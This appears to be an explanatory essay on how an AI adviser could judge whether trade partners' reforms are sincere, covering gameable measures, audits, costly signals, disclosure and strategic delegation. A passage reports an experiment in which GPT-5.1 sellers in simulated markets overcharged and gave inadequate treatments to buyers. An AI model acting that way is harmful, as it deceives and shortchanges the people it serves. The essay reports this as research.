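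A could not learn how hard each policy is to fake by paying random countries to change their policies, so it would have to ask experts. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, from researchers to online workers, to predict how participants would respond to payments. The difficulty of faking implied by their answers had a correlation of just 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Even so, using these guesses to set the weights improved simulated accuracy substantially for one trait and made little difference for the other.

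How the cost of faking grows with the size of the change also matters. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) finds that standard methods of shrinking weights suit cases where the cost rises with the square of the change, but not cases where it depends on the percentage change. The latter might apply if a country with 100 subsidy schemes can hide ten as easily as a country with ten can hide one. Hennessy and Goodhart recommend judging each possible weight by the manipulated data it would produce, rather than by the clean data already on file.

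A lower weight also hurts honest countries. Take a reformer whose natural level is 2 above average and whose gaming ability is 1 below, and a gamer with an average natural level and a gaming ability 1 above. At full weight, both get a tariff cut 1 above average. At 0.59, the reformer gets 0.83 above average and the gamer 0.35. The reformer now ranks higher, as it should, but it deserved a cut 2 above average. The model also treats natural levels as fixed. If countries would really reform for a larger reward, a lower weight gives them less reason to reform. Frankel and Kartik accept that their result can reverse when the designer wants to encourage higher levels.

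### When extra measures help

An adviser can reduce its reliance on one measure by adding others. Suppose it adds a second measure of the same natural level, and each country decides separately how much to exaggerate each one. Extending the formula above to two measures, with the best weights the adviser can commit to, gives these errors:

| Measures used | Total error |
|---|---|
| One measure | 0.29 |
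| Two, where the same countries are good at gaming both | 0.14 |
| Two, where skill at gaming one is unrelated to skill at gaming the other | 0.09 |
| Two, where gaming ability varies five times as widely on the second, with separate weights | 0.19 |
| The same two, with equal weights | 0.35 |

Dividing the weight between two measures gives countries less reason to exaggerate either. If different countries are good at gaming each measure, the errors also partly cancel. Even adding a measure that is easy to game can help if the adviser gives it a small weight, but weighting it equally makes the adviser less accurate than it was with one measure.

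Extra measures do more harm when B passes by reaching a total number of points. Suppose B needs 9 points and can get them by issuing nine decrees, at a total cost of 1.8. If A also awards a point for each supportive speech, and a speech costs B only 0.1, B can pass by giving nine speeches at a total cost of 0.9, half as much as before.

A can avoid this by requiring a minimum on every measure. A country that wants to fake reform then has to fake all of them, which can cost more than reforming, as in the earlier example of the decrees, the stopped payments and the quiet months. But honest countries also have to meet every minimum, and one with a 90% chance of meeting each of five independent minimums has only a 59% chance of meeting them all.

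### Audits and penalties

Changing the weights in the adviser's score cannot help when staged change looks the same as real change in everything the adviser observes. An audit can help by checking evidence the adviser does not observe, such as bank records that show whether exporters still receive money.

Suppose an audit detects staging with probability p before access begins. If it does, B loses access and pays a penalty F. Staging is then worth this much to B:

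10(1 − p) − 2 − pF

Reform is worth 3. B therefore does at least as well by reforming once p(10 + F) reaches 5.

| Penalty F | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 40 | 10% |

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives this condition for a general scoring rule. B saves 5 by staging the change for 2 instead of reforming for 7, and the paper calls this saving a gaming rent. B loses 10 + F if A catches it. An audit that outweighs the rent lets the adviser go back to using a measure it would otherwise have to ignore. Two groups with the same costs and scoring rule may therefore behave differently, one gaming and the other improving, only because one faces stricter audits.

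A weak audit can be almost useless. With no penalty and a 45% chance of detection, B still stages the change, and A loses 3.3 on average. At 50%, B reforms and A gains 3, minus the cost of the inspectors. More inspection than that doesn't change B's choice and can only harm honest countries.

Audits harm genuine reformers because inspectors make mistakes. Suppose an audit wrongly accuses a genuine reformer one-tenth as often as it catches a fake. To deter staging, p(10 + F) now has to reach about 5.6, and B's average gain from reform falls from 3 to 2.4. If the audit accuses reformers more than three-eighths as often as it catches fakes, no level of auditing will persuade B to reform, because any audit strict enough to deter staging would also leave B worse off reforming than doing nothing.

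A rare audit with a heavy penalty deters B as well as a frequent audit with a light one, but the two affect a country that A wrongly accuses differently. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a decision-maker who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers few inspections and the heaviest penalty allowed, while one who counts that harm inspects more and punishes less.

Heavy penalties are seldom available against states, because no court can reliably collect a fine from a government that refuses to pay. If B thinks A has a one in five chance of collecting a penalty of 10, B will treat it as a penalty of 2, and the detection rate A needs rises from 25% to about 42%. B may also doubt that A will try to collect it. Kenya's donors were reluctant to, and A's own importers might object to losing B's goods.

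An audit also has to cover every profitable way of faking. Suppose B can stage the change through its budget for 2 or through state-owned banks for 3. If A inspects only the budget, B uses the banks and gains 7, so the audit makes almost no difference. To deter both, A would have to detect fakes at least 50% of the time in the budget and 40% of the time in the banks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation of inspections is NP-hard when many partners have different but overlapping ways of faking and A can afford only a fixed amount of inspection. The problem becomes manageable if A can buy any amount of inspection at a set price.

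Some gaming may remain even under the best audit. A government that expects to lose the next election would suffer little if A caught it, and detecting gaming often enough to deter such a government might cost more than it saves.

These results assume that partners know the detection rate and that each audit is a single encounter. Research on more realistic conditions is at an early stage. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy or partial verification and more complex penalties among its open problems, and A would face both.

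### Rules that make honesty the best choice

Once p(10 + F) reaches 5, A's rule is incentive compatible, which means that each kind of partner does at least as well by being honest as by pretending. The term comes from mechanism design, a branch of economics. Its basic question, according to Hartline (2015) in *Auction Theory and the Internet*, is how to design an economic system so that selfish behaviour leads to good outcomes.

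A central result in this field is the revelation principle. Suppose A has a complicated rule for dealing with countries that are either able to reform quickly or struggling, and each kind responds in whatever way suits it best. A could use a simpler rule instead: ask B which kind it is, then give it whatever a country of that kind would have ended up with under the old rule. B would have no reason to lie, because if an able B could gain by claiming to be struggling, it could have made the same gain under the old rule by acting as a struggling country does, and would already have been doing so.

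A can therefore use an honest rule to reach any outcome it can reach with a rule that invites pretence. This leaves A far fewer rules to consider, but the honest rule must still give B whatever it would have gained by pretending. If an able B gained 8 by posing as a struggling country, the honest version has to give it 8 openly. B also has to trust A not to use its answer against it later.

The simple form of the principle assumes that pretending requires only a false statement. Björkegren and colleagues note that it can fail in settings like theirs, where people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. The pass mark of 58 in the earlier example kept out undeserving countries only because issuing decrees takes effort. If A just asked each country whether it deserved access, all of them would say yes.

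A designer can expect some falsification and allow for it. According to *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) studied tests in which the person being tested can falsify the inputs at a cost. The best test has a passing standard above the level that qualifies, so even a qualified person has to make an effort to pass. They call this "productive falsification". Such a test can be the most accurate available, but it burdens deserving countries in the same way as the raised pass mark.

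A can also choose a rule that gives B no reason to falsify anything. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points out that such falsification-proof rules do not burden the people they apply to. But the outcome may then depend very little on the score. Suppose A grants partial access that rises with the score. If faking a point costs B 0.2 and full access is worth 10, each point can add no more than 2% of full access. A country with 9 honest points then gets at most 18 percentage points more access than a country with none. If faking a point cost 1, the difference could be up to 90 percentage points. A falsification-proof rule is therefore most useful for measures that are already fairly hard to fake.

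### Paying on results

A could refuse to pay until it has seen the results. But a wait of four periods would drive away an honest B, as shown earlier. A can ease this problem by releasing the reward in stages.

Suppose A grants B access one year at a time for seven years, with a review before each year. Each year of access is worth 2 to B. B discounts by a factor of 0.9 a year, so the whole series is worth 10.4 to it at the start. If B reforms, it gives up 7 once and gains 3.4 overall. If it fakes the change, it gives up 2 before every review for access worth 2, and gains nothing. If A discounts at the same rate, it gives up slightly more than under the original deal and gains 2.7 instead of 3.

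This works only if B has to pay for staging again every year. If one set of false accounts could pass all seven reviews, B would pay 2 once and receive 8.4. It also works only if A stays as strict in later years as in the first. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) analyses a probation in which a bad candidate can pay to fake each test. An employer that can commit in advance keeps the test the same throughout, even when it is nearly certain whether the candidate is good or bad. An employer that cannot commit either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides at once and risks a mistake.

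Escrow helps with penalties that A could not otherwise collect. B deposits something worth 10 with a third party, which returns it if B keeps its promises and gives it to A if B doesn't. This makes a penalty of 10 credible, so a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter B from cheating. But the deposit can be a heavy burden on an honest country. If it earns no interest for three years, B loses 2.7 at the same discount rate, which is almost its whole gain from an honest deal. A poor country may have nothing to deposit. B also risks A disputing the results to get the money. For the same reason, B might ask A to put its side of the bargain in escrow too.

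Automatic reversal withdraws access when a measure falls below a set level, unless A decides otherwise. This gets around officials' reluctance to punish, because access ends if they do nothing. Speed is important because B gains less from staging than from reform if A discovers the staging and ends access before B has had half the benefit. B then keeps less than 5, which is less than 3 after the cost of staging, while reform would have gained it 3. Even then, A can lose up to 3.

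The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which involved no AI adviser, had a provision of this kind. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the provision in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that even an automatic rule depends on states to carry it out.

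Such a rule can also punish a country for bad luck. A drought might force B to bring back emergency payments to farmers, and a fixed trigger would treat these like any other broken promise. If A allows exceptions, B has a reason to claim one.

Results are also proxies, since seven years of results cannot show that B has ended its subsidies permanently. If A pays when B's export prices rise to match production costs, exporters could raise the prices on their invoices and privately refund their customers. This is harder than issuing a decree because it needs the customers' help and leaves records in other countries.

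A is less exposed if it pays for something it values even when B's motives are bad. For example, A could pay for each year in which its imports of the goods B used to subsidise stay below an agreed volume. A's own customs service can count these imports, although it would have to watch for goods that B ships through a third country. If B resumes its subsidies in the eighth year, A does not get the permanent change it wanted, but its producers have had seven years of relief and A does not pay for the eighth.

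## Costly signals and verifiable evidence as measures

Decrees and quiet months are poor measures because an insincere partner can produce them almost as easily as a sincere one. An adviser could instead look for steps that only a sincere partner would find worth taking, or for evidence that a partner can hide but not forge.

### When a signal separates sincere partners from insincere ones

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how a degree could tell employers something even if it taught nothing useful. Studying takes able people less effort, so if a degree is demanding enough, only able people find it worth having. More generally, a signal separates two types when:

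cost to the sincere < value of the prize < cost to the insincere

In the market-access example, access is worth 10. Suppose some governments want to end their export subsidies anyway, perhaps to close a budget deficit, but need access to A's market to win their exporters' support. Others plan to resume the subsidies as soon as they have access. A's adviser asks every applicant to close the state bank that pays the subsidies and sell its branches. This costs a sincere government 3, mostly in redundancy pay, since it no longer needs the bank. It costs an insincere government 12, because it will have to rebuild the bank.

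| | Sincere government | Insincere government |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere cost is 12 | 10 − 3 = 7, closes the bank | 10 − 12 = −2, keeps the bank |
| Insincere cost falls to 4 | 10 − 3 = 7, closes the bank | 10 − 4 = 6, closes the bank |

If closing its bank costs an insincere government 12, the adviser can grant access to every country that does so, and A gains 3 each time. But suppose a foreign bank offers to make the payments discreetly, which cuts that cost to 4. Both types now close their banks, so the adviser can't use closures to tell them apart. Since A loses 6 on each insincere partner, granting access to everyone again benefits A on average only if more than two thirds of the applicants are sincere.

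The signal works because it costs the two types different amounts. A flat application fee would not separate them, however high A set it, because both types would pay a fee of 9 and neither would pay 11.

If faking the step becomes less costly, A can sometimes compensate by asking for a larger one. If both costs grow in proportion to the step, one slightly more than two and a half times as large would cost the insincere government just over 10 and the sincere one just over 7.5. Sincere governments would still take it, but they would lose most of their gain. If faking cost less than 3, it would cost less than sincerity, and A could not tell the two kinds of government apart with a step of any size.

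A larger prize also weakens the signal. If access were worth 13, an insincere government would give up the original 12 to get it. *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* describes the same problem between states. If a state readily rewards cooperation, hostile states have a strong reason to cooperate, so cooperation is weaker evidence of good intentions. A less responsive state learns more about others' intentions but gives up the short-term benefits of cooperating with hostile states.

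### Indices, sunk costs and tied hands

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. He used "signals" for statements and gestures that a state can easily make whether or not it means them, which economists now call cheap talk. Indices, according to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, are too costly or too much a part of the actor's basic make-up to fake.

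For example, an aluminium smelter that makes money only with a subsidy will probably cut its output when the subsidy stops. A can estimate that output by measuring the smelter's heat from satellites. To fake this index, B would have to run its smelters less, which is much of what A's own producers wanted. But an index can still mislead, because B could keep smelter output low and move the subsidies to an industry that A cannot observe as easily.

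*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment, so voters and other domestic audiences punish them if they don't follow through.

If a sunk cost is the same for sincere and insincere types, it separates them only if they value the prize differently. Suppose access is worth 10 to a sincere B but only 5 to an insincere B, which expects A to discover the deception and end access halfway through. If A requires B to pay its exporters 6 in compensation before access begins, an insincere B will refuse, while a sincere B will pay and gain 4.

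A sincere party can sometimes tie its hands at no cost. B could pass a law that lets unsubsidised firms claim damages if the subsidies return. An insincere B already bears a cost of 2 for staging, so expected damages of more than 8 would make staging unprofitable. If B's courts side with the government half the time, the damages awarded have to exceed 16. The adviser therefore has to assess the courts as well as the text of the law. A sincere B still takes some risk, because a recession might force it to bring back a subsidy it had meant to end.

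*International Institutions* (Martin 2010) describes such institutions as a way for states to make commitments and send costly signals. B's membership should count for more with an adviser if B had to change its laws to join or would lose something by leaving.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* extends Fearon's two categories of cost with instalment costs, which a party incurs over time, and reducible costs, which it can later offset. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when low. Retraining workers from subsidised factories might be a reducible cost for B, which recovers the expense only if those workers move to other jobs.

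### Reassurance

A country may also show good intentions by taking a risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation.

Suppose B opens its own market before A has decided whether to open its market in return. If A does not, B loses 8. If A does, a sincere B gains 10, while an insincere B gains only 4 because it would rather protect its industries. If B thinks there is a 60% chance that A will respond:

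- A sincere B expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, so it opens its market.
- An insincere B expects 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8, so it does not.

This depends on what B can do afterwards. If an insincere B could close its market again once A had opened, and gain 9 by doing so, its expected payoff would be 2.2 and it would take the risk too. B also has to trust A to respond. If the chance of a response is 40%, even a sincere B expects to lose 0.8, so partners will seldom move first if the adviser rarely rewards it.

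Kydd applies the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who set out to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have found those divisions hard to give up. Western governments had to interpret the announcement, and an AI adviser could count withdrawn divisions in the same way.

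Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, is less optimistic. Yoder argues that a credible signal has to be costly for a dishonest sender but need not be for an honest one. States can often find signals of their willingness to fight that are costless for honest senders, but proving good intentions usually requires a state to make itself more vulnerable, so even sincere states hesitate. If most sincere states hold back, an insincere state can do the same without revealing its intentions.

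Yoder describes two further problems, and A's adviser would face both. A rising power may cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong, so today's signal may be poor evidence about a country whose economy is growing much faster than A's. The adviser may also misread which issue the signal concerns. If B ends its steel subsidies, it may have accepted A's view of fair trade, or it may have lost interest in steel and still want to dominate the battery market.

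The table gives examples of measures that use these ideas, for advisers on trade or security.

| Idea | Weak measure | Stronger measure |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Statements that a military exercise is defensive | Fuel stocks and field hospitals near the border |
| Sunk cost | Declared intention to disarm | Missile launchers dismantled in front of inspectors |
| Tied hands | A minister's promise to end subsidies | A law that lets other firms claim damages if subsidies return |
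| Reassurance | Speeches in favour of open trade | Tariffs cut before A has responded |

Dismantling launchers also delays a return to the old policy, because B would need time to replace them. This delay may be worth more to A than any information it gets about B's intentions.

### What generative AI did to job applications

A signal can stop working when technology makes it easy to fake. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers send a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Freelancer.com added its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

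Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how well each proposal fitted the job on a scale from 0 to 18, with most weight on signs that the worker had read and responded to the advertisement. They set the scores for customisation to zero if the worker had sent nearly the same text elsewhere. They also measured the time between the worker's first click on the job and the application.

Before ChatGPT, proposals worked much like degrees in Spence's model. Workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better, and the same worker's proposals were better when they took longer to write. Among hired workers, those who had put more effort into their proposals were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, when the average price was about $149.

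By the last four months of the data, the same improvement was worth only about $15. This understates the drop, because scores had become more spread out, so one standard deviation covered more points. The value of each point fell from about $9 to about $3. The score also no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job successfully.

The website's AI tool reversed the link between effort and quality. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that took one minute scored about 5.5 on average, and scores were about 0.6 higher for each doubling of the time spent. With the tool, a one-minute proposal scored about 11, and scores were about 0.7 lower for each doubling. Perhaps some workers spent the extra time editing the tool's draft and made it less specific to the job.

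Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated it with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Star ratings and other visible records couldn't replace the lost information because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The simulation is a more extreme case than the data, because real employers still paid something for a better proposal in 2024.

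Other changes might explain part of the fall in what employers would pay. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so employers may have read each one less carefully. Galdin and Silbert also acknowledge that other researchers have found evidence against the signalling explanation in similar settings. Their own results still fit the signalling explanation fairly well, because employers had paid for customised proposals rather than for good general writing.

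A's adviser would have the same problem if it gave credit for detailed reform plans. A ministry that intended to end its subsidies would once have found such a plan easier to write than a ministry that was only pretending, because it had already worked out which offices to close and which laws to repeal. Now the pretending ministry can get a plausible plan from a language model in an afternoon. The adviser should give the plan little weight unless B also supplies evidence that a model cannot generate, such as redundancy notices that the affected workers confirm they have received.

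### Evidence that a party can withhold but not forge

Verifiable evidence doesn't have to be expensive. Showing a bank statement costs B almost nothing, but if A can check it with the bank, B cannot change the figures and can only choose whether to show it.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that this choice may give B very little protection. Suppose countries have closed 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their subsidy schemes, and each share is equally common. Every country has records that prove its share. A grants access in proportion to its best estimate of the share closed.

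1. If every country stays silent, A's estimate for each is the average, 50%. The countries at 75% and 100% do better by showing their records.
2. Only countries at 0%, 25% and 50% are now silent, so A lowers its estimate for silent countries to 25%. The country at 50% does better by showing its records.
3. The remaining silent countries average 12.5%, so the country at 25% shows its records too.
4. Only the country at 0% has nothing to gain from showing its records. A can treat any silent country as one that has closed no schemes.

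Economists call this unravelling. Each country that discloses makes silence look worse for the rest, so A doesn't need to force anyone to disclose.

The argument depends on how the adviser treats missing information. Statistical programs often fill a gap with the average of the other cases. If A's adviser gave every silent country 50%, the process would stop after the first step. The countries at 0% and 25% would stay silent and receive more access than they had earned, while the country at 50% would get the same access either way. A fixed pass mark can have the same effect. If the adviser started from the average and passed any country with an estimate of at least 50%, every country would pass without showing anything. To prevent this, A would have to announce that it will treat silence as the worst case, and then do so.

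A counterparty can also show a true record that doesn't establish what A needs to know. A bank statement may prove that B closed one account without showing that B closed them all. The unravelling argument works only if A knows what complete evidence would look like and can tell when part of it is missing.

### When an honest party stays silent

Some countries may have no records to show. The economist Ronald Dye worked out the consequences in a 1985 article. Suppose half the countries in the example have no usable records, regardless of how far they have reformed. When a country stays silent, the adviser cannot tell whether it is hiding bad news or has nothing to show.

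Countries whose records show 50% or more still disclose them. Those whose records show 0% or 25% stay silent, as do all the countries without records. The silent countries then average about 39%, so a country that has closed nothing can get 39% by hiding its records, and a country that has closed everything but cannot prove it also gets 39%.

If only one country in ten lacked records, the estimate for silent countries would fall to about 18%. A can therefore make silence more informative by helping partners keep good records before the review. It should also ask why records are missing, because a country that expects bad news has a reason not to keep them.

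Even a country with good news may have secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. In their model, one state might arm secretly, and the other can watch it more or less closely. If τ is the chance of detecting secret arming, a deal based on inspections needs:

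τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

Below τ_min, the inspected state would cheat because it would probably get away with it. Above τ_max, the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather break the deal and use its military advantage. If τ_min is higher than τ_max, no level of inspection works for both sides.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if states did not fear what the other side would do with the evidence from inspections, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors could make detection nearly certain, and the inspecting state would be no worse off than without a deal, so distrust alone does not explain why arms control fails in their model.

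Iraq is their clearest example. Its government obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996. But in 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. The agencies were not reassured by the lack of direct evidence, because Iraq was good at concealment.

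The agencies had some reason for this. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended. An adviser that treated obstruction as proof of guilt would have been wrong about Iraq's weapons but partly right about its intentions. It would have made the unravelling inference when full disclosure was dangerous for B.

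Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose the weakness of its forces. The great powers still managed to limit large warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage. Coe and Vaynman find a similar pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

These cases suggest that A should choose evidence that B can show without revealing much else. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants, but weapons work could go on at many military bases. Similarly, A could ask for records of payments to exporters instead of B's entire budget, which would also reveal its military spending.

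Trade reviews can also expose secrets. As shown earlier, A needs a 50% chance of detection if it cannot impose a penalty. Suppose inspectors who can achieve this also see B's customer lists, and A's companies use the lists to take business worth 4 from B. B would have gained 3 from reform, so an honest B would now lose 1 overall and refuse the inspection.

A capable AI adviser may make partners more reluctant to share evidence, because it can find much more in the same documents. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying (2021)* points out that AI and small satellites can make arms control easier to monitor and espionage more effective. A neutral inspector could examine B's records and tell A only whether B had met the condition. That would limit what A learned, but B would have to trust the inspector not to leak the rest.

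### Verifiable services in a market of AI agents

Evidence also has to change what the parties do. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested this in simulated markets where sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need, as a garage does with car repairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played all the buyers and sellers.

Each market had four buyers and four sellers. A buyer had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. A buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

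Without rules, a seller could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under the rule that Erlei and Meub call verifiability, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so the seller had to charge the matching price. But a seller could still give the cheap treatment to someone with a big problem.

In theory, verifiability makes sellers honest, because buyers can work out a seller's incentives from its prices. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 on either, so it has no reason to give the wrong one. Buyers should prefer such sellers, and competition should force the others to copy them. Total income should then double from 12 to 24 per round.

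Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each version and compared them with a 2011 experiment on human participants. Efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that the market achieved, after allowing for what people could earn outside it. Some sellers had no stated objective, while others were told to maximise their own income, to seek fairness, or to maximise the combined income of buyer and seller. The table covers the markets in which buyers could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

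| Participants | Efficiency without verifiability | Efficiency with verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, self-interested sellers | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness-seeking sellers | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, sellers maximising combined income | 87% | 95% |

When buyers could recognise sellers, verifiability raised efficiency from 14% to 46% among humans and from 19% to 35% with self-interested AI sellers. It lowered efficiency with the other three kinds of AI seller, though only slightly with two of them.

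The AI buyers seem to have looked at prices and ignored the sellers' motives. In a separate set of one-round markets with verifiability, sellers with no stated objective charged 4 and 7 on average, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. Every buyer bought from them anyway. Self-interested sellers charged 5 and 9, which gave them the same profit on either treatment, and no buyer bought from them. The standard theory predicts that buyers would do the opposite.

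In the longer markets, competition pushed prices down, but self-interested sellers and those with no stated objective gave the cheap treatment to nearly everyone with a big problem. Buyers could verify which treatment they received but not whether it was the one they needed. B could exploit A's adviser in the same way if the adviser verified that B had abolished a subsidy but didn't check whether that subsidy was the one helping B's exporters.

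The results come from a single model with particular instructions, so another model might interpret prices better. In the one-round markets, every buyer took part when a different rule required sellers to solve the buyer's problem, although many sellers still overcharged. A principal that relies on a language model to read evidence could also have it do a simple calculation before choosing, such as comparing the seller's profit on each treatment.

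### The price of better measures

A costly signal may waste more than it saves. Suppose 100 countries apply for access. A can require them to close their subsidy banks, at the original costs of 3 and 12, or decide without a signal.

| Sincere applicants | A's policy | A's total gain | Applicants' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Grants access to all, no signal | 120 | 1,000 |
| 80 | Requires the signal | 240 | 560 |
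| 50 | Refuses access to all, no signal | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Requires the signal | 150 | 350 |

With 80 sincere applicants, A gains 120 by requiring the signal, but the applicants lose 440. Sincere countries lose 240 of that by closing their banks, and insincere countries lose the rest because they no longer get access. With only 50 sincere applicants, A would refuse everyone without the signal, so requiring it benefits both A and the sincere applicants.

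Galdin and Silbert's simulation also suggests that losing a signal can do less harm than expected. Total gains in the market fell by only 1% when written proposals stopped carrying information, partly because workers no longer spent time writing them. Able workers who lost jobs bore much more of the harm than employers.

A costly signal can also exclude a country that is sincere but poor. If such a country had to borrow its redundancy pay at a high interest rate, closing the bank might cost it 11, and it would not apply. But an insincere, rich country that valued access at 15 would pay the 12. An adviser that judged sincerity only by whether a country had closed a bank would be wrong about both.

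A could help by refunding part of the cost. If A paid slightly less than 2 to every applicant that closed its bank, the poor country's cost would fall to just over 9, and the country would apply. An insincere country that valued access at 10 would still face a cost of just over 10 and stay away. The refund would use up nearly two thirds of A's gain of 3 from each sincere partner, so A might prefer to offer it only to countries that could show they were poor.

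A partner can also game a measure of cost by spending visibly on the wrong thing. If the adviser counted money spent on reform, B could spend 12 on a headquarters for a new reform agency and still own a building worth 11. If the adviser counted dismantled equipment, B could scrap machines it had already planned to replace. Both would look expensive without making it harder for B to bring back its subsidies.

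Experiments with people also give a reason not to treat cost as a measure of sincerity. The research group LEVYNA reports three studies with more than 2,200 participants, who could send a signal of commitment before playing a cooperation game. Under time pressure, expensive signals distinguished cooperators from selfish players more clearly but did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. When participants had more time to think, cooperators were more likely to choose cheap signals, which predicted later cooperation more reliably.

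A's adviser should therefore estimate what each step would cost a government that planned to cheat, minus anything that government would keep or recover, and update the estimate when faking becomes cheaper. Closing the subsidy bank was good evidence until a foreign bank offered to make the payments. An adviser that still used the old cost of 12 would keep granting access to insincere partners.

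## When a publicly known objective strengthens the principal

An audit deters staging only if B knows about it, so A has a reason to publish at least part of what its adviser does. A has the same reason to publish what its adviser will refuse. Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain by being unable to give way, provided the other side knows it.

### Gaining by being unable to yield

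In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to him, insisting on the lower price may not persuade her. So he makes a binding bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, she can sell for $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer can save up to $4,000 by giving up the freedom to pay more.

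A principal can commit itself through a representative as well as through a bet. It may send someone whose instructions nobody can change before the talks end, or someone whose incentives differ from its own. Schelling's example of the first is American officials who negotiate tariffs under a law that Congress will not meet in time to amend. As an example of the second, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents. An AI adviser could fill the first role if it had a fixed price limit, and the second if it were scored on something different from what its principal wants.

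Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he continually saw his ideas confirmed during his five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, though this is a practitioner's memory rather than a test. He also concedes in his essay that an observer can rarely tell whether a negotiator is using the tactic on purpose.

The tactic can backfire when both sides use it. If the seller has bound herself to take no less than $19,000 before she hears of the buyer's bet, there is no sale, even though both would have gained from one.

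### Two firms and a sales credit

Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for deliberately choosing a representative whose aims differ from one's own. John Vickers applied the idea in the 1980s to firms whose owners set their managers' incentives, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) later did the same.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. The price is 12 minus their total output, and each firm chooses its output without seeing the other's. If firm 2 produces q₂, firm 1 maximises its profit by producing (12 − q₂)/2. When both maximise profit, each produces 4 and earns 16, at a price of 4.

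Now firm 1's owner publicly gives its agent a credit of 3 for every unit sold, on top of the profit. The agent acts as if the price were 3 higher and produces (15 − q₂)/2. Firm 2 knows this and produces less, because firm 1's extra output lowers the price. The only outputs that fit both rules are 6 for firm 1 and 3 for firm 2.

| Credit per unit sold | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
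|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 for firm 1, public | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 for firm 1, secret | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 10 |
| 2.4 for both firms, public | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

The profits exclude the credit, which is only used to score the agent. Firm 1 earns more with an agent that doesn't maximise profit than with one that does, entirely because firm 2 cuts its output. If the credit is secret, firm 2 still produces 4, firm 1 produces too much, and its profit falls by 2.25. In effect, the public credit makes firm 1's owner the leader in a Stackelberg game with firm 2's agent.

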